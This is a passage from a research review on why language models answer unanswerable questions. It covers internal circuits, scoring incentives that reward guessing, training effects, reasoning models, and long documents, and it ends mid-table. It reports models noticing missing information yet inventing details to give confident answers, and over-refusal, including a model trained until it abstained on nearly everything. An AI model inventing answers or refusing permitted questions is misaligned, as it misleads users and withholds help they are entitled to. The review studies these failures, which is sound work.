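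The effects of amplifying the components fit their labels better. Tripling the output of the commitment-promoting components cut over-refusal from 32.0% to 21.0% and raised the false-answer rate from 29.6% to 41.8%. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components cut the false-answer rate to 19.7% and raised over-refusal to 41.5%. As in the steering experiments, these changes mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other.

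Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the outputs by as much as 1,000. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated over-refusal, while amplifying the abstention-promoting ones barely changed the false-answer rate. They conclude that the push towards answering is intrinsically stronger. However, every token outside the list of 17 counts as an answer. Multiplying a component by 1,000 puts a model in a state far from those that occurred in training, and if it then produces nonsense, that will usually count as an answer, so the results at moderate strengths are better evidence.

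### A policy based on the circuit

The margin is the sum of all the pushes, so it doesn't show where each one came from. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the separate pushes from the circuit to predict the probability that a question was answerable, and made the model abstain when that probability was too low.

| | Margin with a threshold of zero | Circuit-based policy |
|---|---|---|
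| Accuracy at deciding whether to answer | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| Over-refusal rate | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| False-answer rate | 29.6% | about 24.5% |

The last figure in the table can be calculated from the other two, because half of the test questions were answerable. Most of the 12.2-point gain in accuracy therefore came from fewer unnecessary refusals. The policy prevented only about one false answer in six, even though the paper presents false answers as the problem to solve.

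The choice of components mattered, since the same kind of network trained on random components outside the circuit was no more accurate than the margin alone. The network mattered less, since a simple linear classifier on the circuit's pushes achieved 10.6 points of the 12.2-point average gain. Accuracy rose by 21.6 points on KUQ but by only 8.0 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7.0 on MuSiQue. KUQ's unanswerable questions may be easier to recognise from their wording, like those in SelfAware. The policy still improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two datasets it had not seen in training.

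### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Other researchers have studied how a model handles a name it doesn't recognise. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

They used a sparse autoencoder to search for signs of recognition. This is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can identify. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

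When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model greatly reduced refusals. The model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented details when they strengthened the "known" feature. These interventions were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

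Part of the effect runs through the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. Yet this internal distinction did not make the model's account of its own knowledge reliable. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

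Anthropic reached a related conclusion in 2025 by tracing the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found that the model declines to answer by default, and that features for known entities suppress this refusal. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes that these features sometimes suppress it wrongly. If a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has learned little about the person, it can make up an answer.

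This account and the one from Nguyen and colleagues describe opposite defaults. Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to decline unless recognition overrides that tendency, while in their ten models the early layers favour answering and later layers have to correct it. Both accounts could be right, because the models and questions differ. Gemma 2 2B does not clearly fit either one. Strengthening its "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, while removing its "unknown" feature reduced them a lot. Its refusals therefore seem to come more from a signal that unfamiliar names trigger than from a default that familiar names switch off.

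Name recognition can explain false answers about invented players better than false answers to questions that leave out essential facts. The question about the dog's prednisone contains only familiar words, so a feature for unfamiliar names would not activate. If familiar words also help to suppress refusal, they might make a false answer more likely, but Ferrando and colleagues did not test questions like this one.

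### Does a readable signal mean that the model knows?

Nguyen and colleagues describe false answers of this kind as failures of control rather than knowledge, in which the model detects that it can't answer but fails to act on it. They argue that if the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance, the hidden state behind it must contain information about answerability. That is correct, but it is little evidence that the model has detected the gap. The hidden state is computed from the question and passage, so they must contain the information too, and they can't detect anything.

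A probe may also learn something other than answerability, such as the differences in wording that let a word-counting classifier score 0.87 on SelfAware. Testing a probe on a different kind of question makes this shortcut less useful. Wagner's SelfAware probe kept some of its accuracy on CREPE. For Gemma 2 2B, the SelfAware probe also had an AUROC of 0.76 on his questions about real and invented countries, and a probe trained on those questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware.

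Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found even less consistent transfer in Gemma 2. Their probe, trained on SQuAD 2.0, was about 90% accurate on that dataset and also did well on equations in which a variable had no value. But it did badly when a short text mentioned a person and the question asked the model whether it knew that person's age. The text never gave the age, so the model could answer only from memory, which was possible for the actor Gerard Butler but not for the unknown Tania Scott.

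That failure is informative because the correct label depended on what the model had learned rather than on what the text contained. A probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 learns to detect whether a passage supports an answer, not whether the model can give one. The directions that transferred well had an easier test, since all four of their main datasets paired a question with a passage. They were less accurate on SelfAware and much less accurate on CREPE.

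Heindrich and colleagues also found individual features that worked well on the age questions, but a search using SQuAD 2.0 did not select them. A model may therefore have several partial signals for different kinds of missing information, rather than a single signal for "unanswerable". In that case, a probe could fail on new questions even though the model has a signal for them.

Some apparent failures come from wrong labels in the data. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* reports a manual check of 100 questions that its method appeared to misclassify. The label was wrong in 26 cases, and only 53 were clear failures of the method.

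Interventions are stronger evidence than probes that a model uses a signal, because they show that changing the signal changes the reply. Erasing answerability from Flan-UL2's hidden state reduced its ability to abstain correctly, and removing part of the commit-abstain circuit had the same effect in the newer models. Steering is less conclusive, because a direction that makes a model refuse everything could represent either "say that you can't answer" or "this question has no answer".

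Models therefore seem to detect gaps often and sometimes use that information, but it would be too strong to say that they always detect the gap and answer anyway. If a model reliably detected every gap, someone reading the right components could decide almost perfectly when it should abstain. On SQuAD 2.0, the circuit-based policy was right only 74.5% of the time, so many false answers could result from a weak signal rather than one that the model overrode.

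All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had between 2 and 35 billion parameters, and their developers had released the weights. Researchers outside the laboratories can't run these experiments on the strongest commercial models, whose internal signals may be more accurate or have more influence on the reply.

The margin also describes only the first token of a reply. For these ten models, it agreed with the full reply 97.6% of the time, and most of the exceptions began as an answer but ended as an abstention. This figure depends on what counts as an abstention. One SQuAD 2.0 passage says that many of Labour's key figures were not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and the question asks whose key figures were returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's were not. Nguyen and colleagues present this as a false answer, although it could also be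 read as correcting the question. The first token is even less informative for a model that writes out its reasoning before replying, because the reasoning can begin the same way whether the model later answers or abstains.

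## How training and longer reasoning change abstention

If a model computes a usable signal that information is missing but answers anyway, its training may never have given it a reason to act on that signal. Most tests of language models give no such reason, because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that guessing is always the better policy under this scoring. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns zero.

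They illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions under two scoring rules.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, accuracy only | Score, one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

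o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse. When Gemini 3 Pro answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers differed, its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. Under a scoring rule that deducts one point per error, the same change raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

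### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

points for giving it. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, set *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*) and solve for the penalty:

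*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. At 90% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right.

For unanswerable questions, *p* has to include the chance that the question has an answer. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to its answer being right if the question is complete, but a 40% probability to something being missing. Its overall probability of being right is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it should abstain under the 3-point penalty. The model's confidence in its own words is closer to 0.9, so a model that relies on that figure alone will answer despite the penalty.

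Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for wrong answers, so that a model can adjust to it. When told in the prompt that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

### Training on problems that all have answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards builds the same scoring rule into training. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common version, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose three of eight attempts are right, four are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.375, so each right answer is 0.625 above average and each of the other attempts is 0.375 below. Training therefore discourages the abstention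 exactly as much as the wrong answers. If all eight attempts fail, they all equal the average, and training favours none of them. When every problem in the training set is solvable, this method can therefore discourage abstaining but never encourage it.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on unanswerable questions, before and after reinforcement finetuning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or less on the same set. None of the four had abstained often before training. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box counted, so some of the models may have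 used other words to point out a gap in the question.

The researchers also replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. On new unanswerable problems of the same kind, abstention rose from 2% or less to between 73% and 90% in three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reached only 1% and needed a training mix with 30% unanswerable problems. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less.

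Abstention also rose on SelfAware, from 9% to 99% for one model, and Shi and colleagues conclude from this that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would have scored just as well.

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small Qwen model on solvable school mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for "I don't know". Before this training, the model got about 70% of the problems it attempted right. By the rule above, abstaining should become the better policy once its reward exceeds 70% of the reward for a correct answer. No run with an abstention reward below that threshold ended in mass abstention. With a high enough reward,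 though, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the test problems. The rule is supposed to separate the questions a model can answer from those it can't, but training with a single abstention reward moved the model towards abstaining on nearly everything. Other methods make the reward more specific. In *Abstain-R1*, for example, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also check that the model names what is missing.

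### One model at each stage of training

Reinforcement learning is usually the last of several training steps. A base model, trained only to predict the next word, first learns to imitate example replies through supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then makes it favour replies that people or other models rated higher. The developers of Tülu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1, released a copy after each step, so Kirichenko and colleagues were able to run *AbstentionBench* on all of them. The figures are averages over all the datasets.

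| Stage | 8B accuracy | 8B abstention recall | 70B accuracy | 70B abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Preference training | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Verifiable rewards | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Training raised abstention overall, except on questions with underspecified context, such as the one about the dog with no stated weight. Recall in this category dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, and the finished 8B model did worse on it than the base model. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few prompts with missing details. If nearly every example pairs a complete question with a full answer, a model has little opportunity to learn any other response.

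The last step, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, lowered average recall by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues treat this as a warning about verifiable rewards. The drop fits the incentive argument, but it is small for a benchmark whose judge misclassifies about one reply in eight. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, built on the same base as the smaller Tülu model, had a recall of 66%, compared with 51% for the finished Tülu model. Training data and methods therefore mattered far more than the final step did.

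### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, show a bigger drop. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary instruction-following models they were made from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
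| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

The paper reports an average drop of 24%, which matches the falls of 20 and 28 percentage points in the table. The models lost about a third of their initial recall. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training helps most.

One question was how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving when it is 3 metres above the ground. The shortened version gave neither the ladder's length nor any other speed. The working from s1.1 stated several times that the length was missing and suggested that the user might have forgotten it. The model then tried 5 metres because that is common in textbooks, tried other lengths, worked backwards from the four options, and chose 6√2 metres per second. The judge found many more expressions of uncertainty when its input included the working as well as the final answer.

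Kirichenko and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning within a single model, s1.1, by cutting off its working after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and making it answer. Its accuracy rose with the limit. Recall stayed flat on the shortened school arithmetic problems and fell on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill's recall also fell on the science and harder mathematics questions, but on the easier sets the model often stopped before the lowest limit, so the limits often made no difference there.

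The method may make these models seem less likely to abstain than they are, because the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" after the reasoning, which encourages a definite reply. But they used the same words at every reasoning limit for s1.1, so the wording can't explain why the model's recall fell as the limit rose.

OpenAI's o1 didn't follow the pattern. Users can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and the table gives its recall at each setting.

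| Reasoning effort | GPQA-Abstain | GSM8K-Abstain | MMLU-Math-Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 96% | 71% |
| Medium | 78% | 95% | 70% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 68% |

Only the science questions (GPQA) show a large effect, where the middle setting was best. OpenAI doesn't disclose what the setting changes. Still, o1's average recall across the benchmark was about the same as most ordinary models', so training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily lower it by 20 points.

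### Noticing the gap and carrying on

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) made four sets of unsolvable problems to study how reasoning models respond: 50 formulas with undefined letters, 300 simple stories followed by a question from a different story, 582 school problems with one number removed, and 58 competition problems without a necessary condition. When asked only "What is the value of *a*?", DeepSeek R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

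The next table gives results for the 582 school problems and their intact originals. The first three models are ordinary and the last three are reasoning models.

| Model | Tokens, intact problem | Tokens, number removed | Abstention, number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
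| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The ordinary models wrote slightly less when a number was missing, and the reasoning models wrote roughly two to four times as much. For most of them the extra text didn't lead to abstention, but o1 again did as well as the best ordinary model.

Fan and colleagues then split the working of four open reasoning models into steps and had GPT-4o check each step for doubts about whether the problem could be solved. On the school problems, 83% to 100% of responses contained such a doubt, which on average first appeared within the first four steps. DeepSeek R1 expressed doubt in 95.5% of its responses and abstained in 16.5%.

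DeepSeek R1 hedged more when a problem was missing a number, using words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per problem, compared with about 4 times per complete problem. Much of the extra reasoning repeated earlier steps with small changes. Using these words is not the same as concluding that a problem is unanswerable, and a model trained to question its own work may also use them on answerable problems.

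Models can also learn the habit from another model's responses. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas. Its replies became longer and it abstained less often on the school problems. This was a harsh test because R1 had abstained on only 6% of those formulas, so nearly all of the examples showed a failure to abstain. But the result may help explain the behaviour of s1.1 and the DeepSeek R1 Distill models, which learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning.

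Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested whether models could have abstained partway through their reasoning. They gave five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters the unanswerable competition problems created by Shi and colleagues. The prompt told the models to make no assumptions, and to write "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information. Abstention rates ranged from 17% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B. In some failures, the model invented the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and gave an answer. In the others, it was still going over the problem when it reached the 10,000-token limit.

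Liu and colleagues interrupted these failed responses at natural breaks, such as each "wait", and told the model to answer immediately. More than half of the responses that had run out of tokens contained at least one point where the model would have abstained correctly. Many responses that had ended in an invented answer also contained such a point, and this was more common in the larger models. When asked at the same points why the problem was unanswerable, the models usually explained it correctly.

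Both results probably overstate how much the models had recognised. A long response contains many breaks, and a model was credited with recognising the problem if it abstained at just one of them. The request for an explanation also reveals that the problem is unanswerable, which the model was supposed to detect itself. The probes are less open to these objections. Liu and colleagues trained them on hidden states recorded while the models worked through 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and for most of the models their accuracy exceeded 80% by the end. In the failed responses, the models had some information about the gap but were less likely to act on it, since they gave "I don't know" a lower probability at the breaks than they did in the successful responses.

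One system monitored the model's hidden states and prompted it to abstain when they indicated that information was missing. Without retraining the models, this raised abstention to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on the solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

### Rewarding models for stopping

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) begins with a study of how people handle the same kinds of question. The researchers recruited 126 participants online and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant judged six questions from a pool of 24 as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing. Some questions carried a larger bonus than others.

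The participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, but they were better at recognising answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both kinds. Reasoning models from six families abstained less reliably than the participants did, and their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, who saw examples of both kinds beforehand and had to decide explicitly whether each question had an answer. The models wrote free-form replies, although their prompt told them to abstain if information was missing.

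In the models, the first mention of missing information came within roughly the first quarter of the working. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward for stopping soon after it:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × *correct* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*.

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the working, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. Another language model finds *k*. Suppose a model working on the prednisone question writes in its fifth sentence that the dog's weight is missing.

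| What the model does next | *n* | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after one more sentence and asks for the weight | 6 | 0.92 |
| Writes 15 more sentences, then asks for the weight | 20 | 0.63 |
| Writes 15 more sentences, then gives a dose | 20 | 0.13 |

A model could also raise its reward by making the remark later, but in the 4-billion-parameter models the remark stayed in about the same place and the reasoning after it got shorter.

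The researchers trained four reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. For comparison, they also trained the models with two other rewards, one for correctness alone and one that combined correctness with a length penalty. The new reward raised abstention recall by 17.5 points on average according to the paper's results section, or 14.7% according to its abstract. All three rewards improved recall significantly, and they differed more in their side effects than in their effect on recall.

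| Reward | Tokens of working, unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | −2 points |
| Correctness and stopping after noticing a gap | 591 | −3 points |
| Correctness and a length penalty | 243 | −9 points |

The correctness-only reward also improved abstention while shortening the reasoning by only 7%, although the title credits efficient reasoning with the improvement. All three rewards counted abstaining on an unanswerable question as correct. The reward term for stopping early mainly saved tokens, and it reduced accuracy much less than a plain length penalty did. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so the gains could be smaller on unfamiliar material.

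### Is the reasoning or the reward to blame?

That comparison is the best evidence that the harm comes mostly from what training rewards. Recall improved while the reasoning stayed almost as long as before, which should not have happened if long reasoning itself prevented abstention. Shi and colleagues' results support this, since changing a tenth of the training problems restored abstention without removing the reasoning. There is further reason to doubt that reasoning is harmful in itself, because the audio models rejected more lists containing only wrong options after reasoning step by step.

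However, longer reasoning can reduce abstention in a model that has already learned to answer everything. s1.1 abstained less on UMWP as the limit on its reasoning length rose, with nothing else changed. The ladder problem suggests that this happens because a model that has learned to finish with an answer can use each further step to try another assumption, and one of them may eventually lead to something that looks like a solution.

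Most of these experiments used open models from 2024 and 2025, because researchers need both the reasoning version and the ordinary version of a model to isolate the effect of reasoning training. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six such pairs, including the more recent Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions were still worse than the ordinary ones at abstaining, relative to how well they answered.

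The strongest commercial models usually have no such counterpart to test, and the results for them are mixed. In a test of factual questions with known answers, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that an error would lose them the equivalent of 3 or 9 points. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but still guessed so often that they scored below the zero they would have got by never answering. On the satellite-image questions that lacked evidence, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol nearly always abstained.

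## How the length of a text affects detection

Most of the unanswerable questions discussed so far came alone or with a short passage. People also give models whole contracts, patient records and folders of documents, and ask about things that may not be in them. One sentence is enough to show that the text answers such a question, but a model has to check all of the text to establish that the answer is missing.

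### Finding an answer and ruling one out

Suppose a doctor asks a model for a patient's potassium level on 3 April. If a note from that day gives the result, the model only has to find that note. If nobody measured potassium that day, the model has to reject every note that looks relevant, such as a potassium result from 2 April or a sodium result from 3 April. If it wrongly accepts any given passage with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *n* passages is

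1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1%, the formula gives about 10% for 10 passages and 63% for 100. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a law. Real mistakes are not independent, since a model that mistakes one sodium result for potassium may well do it again. Models also do not judge passages one at a time.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, found a related asymmetry in a simpler task. They gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%, even though the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. The researchers then tested three of the models with lines from *Harry Potter* inserted instead of lines deleted. On the poems, these models identified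 the inserted lines almost perfectly, whereas their scores for deleted lines had ranged from about 30% to 74%.

The researchers suspect that the cause is attention, because a model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by an average of 35.7%. This fits the explanation, but a placeholder also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause. The models in this test also had the complete original for comparison, whereas a model given an unanswerable question has no complete version to check it against.

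### Documents of up to 200,000 tokens

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on sets of documents totalling 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. The largest set is roughly 150,000 words, about the length of two novels. In total, the models processed and produced 172 billion tokens. Roig works for the company Kamiwaza AI.

A program filled a database with invented facts and wrote the documents from fixed templates. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have memorised the answers, and the program could score replies against the database without a judge model. Some of the unanswerable questions were about entities that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others were about details that a particular document left out.

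Each model ran at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. The table gives the lowest of the four false-answer rates, so ordinary use would usually produce more false answers.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
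| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Average of the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |

All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens gave more false answers at that length than at 32,000. Their average false-answer rate rose by only 3 points from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, then by more than 12 points from there to 200,000. Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 7 gave fewer false answers at 128,000.

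Roig stresses that the best rate was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, while every model exceeded 10% at 200,000. These figures come from different models, because Roig tested only models that natively supported the longer input at 200,000 tokens. That excluded GLM 4.5, which achieved the 1.19%, and the next four best models at 32,000. The best model at 200,000 tokens was Qwen3 Next, whose rate rose about 3 points from 7.0%.

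GLM 4.6 had by far the largest increase, but it also got much worse at finding facts that the documents did contain. Its accuracy on questions about a single document fell from about 95% to 58%, so its performance seems to have dropped sharply overall at this length, not only its ability to notice missing information.

Models that are equally good at finding facts in texts of the same length can differ widely in how well they notice that facts are missing. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but Llama gave false answers to 49.5% of the unanswerable questions and GLM to 3.4%. For most models, the effect of length was much smaller than this difference between Llama and GLM.

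The study can't show that length itself caused the increase. The documents were all built from the same templates, so larger sets also contained more entries resembling the one in the question. Roig also tested no commercial models, only open ones from 2025 or earlier.

### Patient records

Adding text can reduce abstention at much shorter lengths too. In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) used a language model to turn the anonymised hospital records of 385 patients into conversations between patient and clinician. They then wrote 1,500 questions about lab results and medications that the conversations left out, so the correct reply was always that there was not enough information. The table shows how often four models abstained when given no record, only the patient's last visit, or the full record.

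| Model | No record | Last visit only | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.5% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 92.6% | 74.7% |

All four models abstained most often when given only the last visit. The full records averaged about 5,900 input tokens per question, compared with about 850 for the last visit, but were still far below the models' input limits.

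Part of the difference came from the scoring. The program that counted abstentions missed many that the models worded in unexpected ways, especially when they were given the full record. When Wang and colleagues used a more lenient program, the average gap between the last visit and the full record shrank from 16 points to 9.

The low figures with no record are harder to trust. A model that has seen nothing about a patient should always abstain, and Haiku appears never to have done so. But Haiku also scored only 1% without a record on a set of four-option treatment questions, where random guessing would have scored 25%, so it was probably refusing in words that the program did not recognise. The lenient program raised the four-model average without a record only from 31% to 35%, though it may have missed such refusals too.

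Giving a model only the last visit does not solve the problem, because most of the results needed for the answerable lab questions came from earlier visits. The four models answered 12% to 16% of these questions correctly with only the last visit, compared with 78% to 84% with the full record.

A fairer way to shorten a record is to select the parts that bear on the question. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, tested this on MedLoCoMo, a set of synthetic patient histories averaging about 35,000 tokens. Of their 1,000 questions, 286 assumed something the history did not support. The models received either the full history or up to 7,000 tokens of facts retrieved from it. Another model had extracted these facts, and a search had ranked them by similarity to the question. Across four small models, the share of unanswerable questions handled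 correctly rose from 14.8% with the full history to 33.5% with the retrieved facts.

Much of that gain came from Mistral 7B, whose score rose from 17.1% to 62.2%. With the full history, Mistral gave valid replies to only 179 of the 1,000 questions, and Akinrele and colleagues counted the rest as wrong. The average score of the other three models rose from 14.0% to 23.9%, with Qwen3 8B improving only from 16.8% to 18.5%.

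Those three models also got worse on answerable questions, falling from 57.4% to 47.7%, so they may just have become more cautious. When the extracted facts were combined with passages from the original conversations, within the same 7,000-token limit, their average rose to 25.4% on unanswerable questions and 61.8% on answerable ones. This is better evidence that selection helps, although two judge models disagreed about roughly a fifth of the replies.

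Retrieval shifts the work of checking everything in the record from the model to the search program. If the search misses the one note that contains the answer, the model will abstain on a question it could have answered from the full record.

### Length, related material and missed evidence

A longer text could increase false answers because length itself impairs the model, because more of the text relates to the question without answering it, or because the model overlooks something important. The studies of documents and patient records changed several of these factors at once.

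*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of length by inserting up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the information in a problem and the question about it. The padding was essays in some tests and blank space in others. With essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B could still copy out the information word for word for 97% of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. When the researchers masked the padding so that the models could not attend to it, Llama's accuracy on programming problems still fell by 50 points and Mistral 7B's by 8. Larger commercial models mostly lost less, and GPT-4o still added up variables perfectly after 30,000 blank tokens.

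Length alone can therefore impair reasoning, but all of these problems had answers. So did the questions in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), which reports that accuracy falls as irrelevant text accumulates around the answer. Neither study measures false answers to unanswerable questions, and in one example from Du and colleagues, a model made the opposite error and treated an answerable problem as unanswerable. The problem states that *x*₁ is 100, *x*₂ equals *x*₁, and *x*₃ is *x*₂ + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model worked out that *x*₂ was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of *x*₂ and could not determine *x*₃.

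Du and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy lost on long prompts by having the model first copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem from that copy in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school arithmetic from 35.5% to 66.7%. An unanswerable question may have no relevant information to copy, so the model would have to recognise that the information is missing and return nothing at the first step.

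Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, included questions whose answers were absent from the text. They inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a long series of novels and stories, and condensed the text to ten lengths, from 10% to 100% of the longest input each model could accept. The next table shows results for a prompt that did not mention abstaining.

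| Model | Longest text (tokens) | Abstained correctly, all lengths | Abstained correctly, longest text | Found stated facts, all lengths | Found stated facts, longest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
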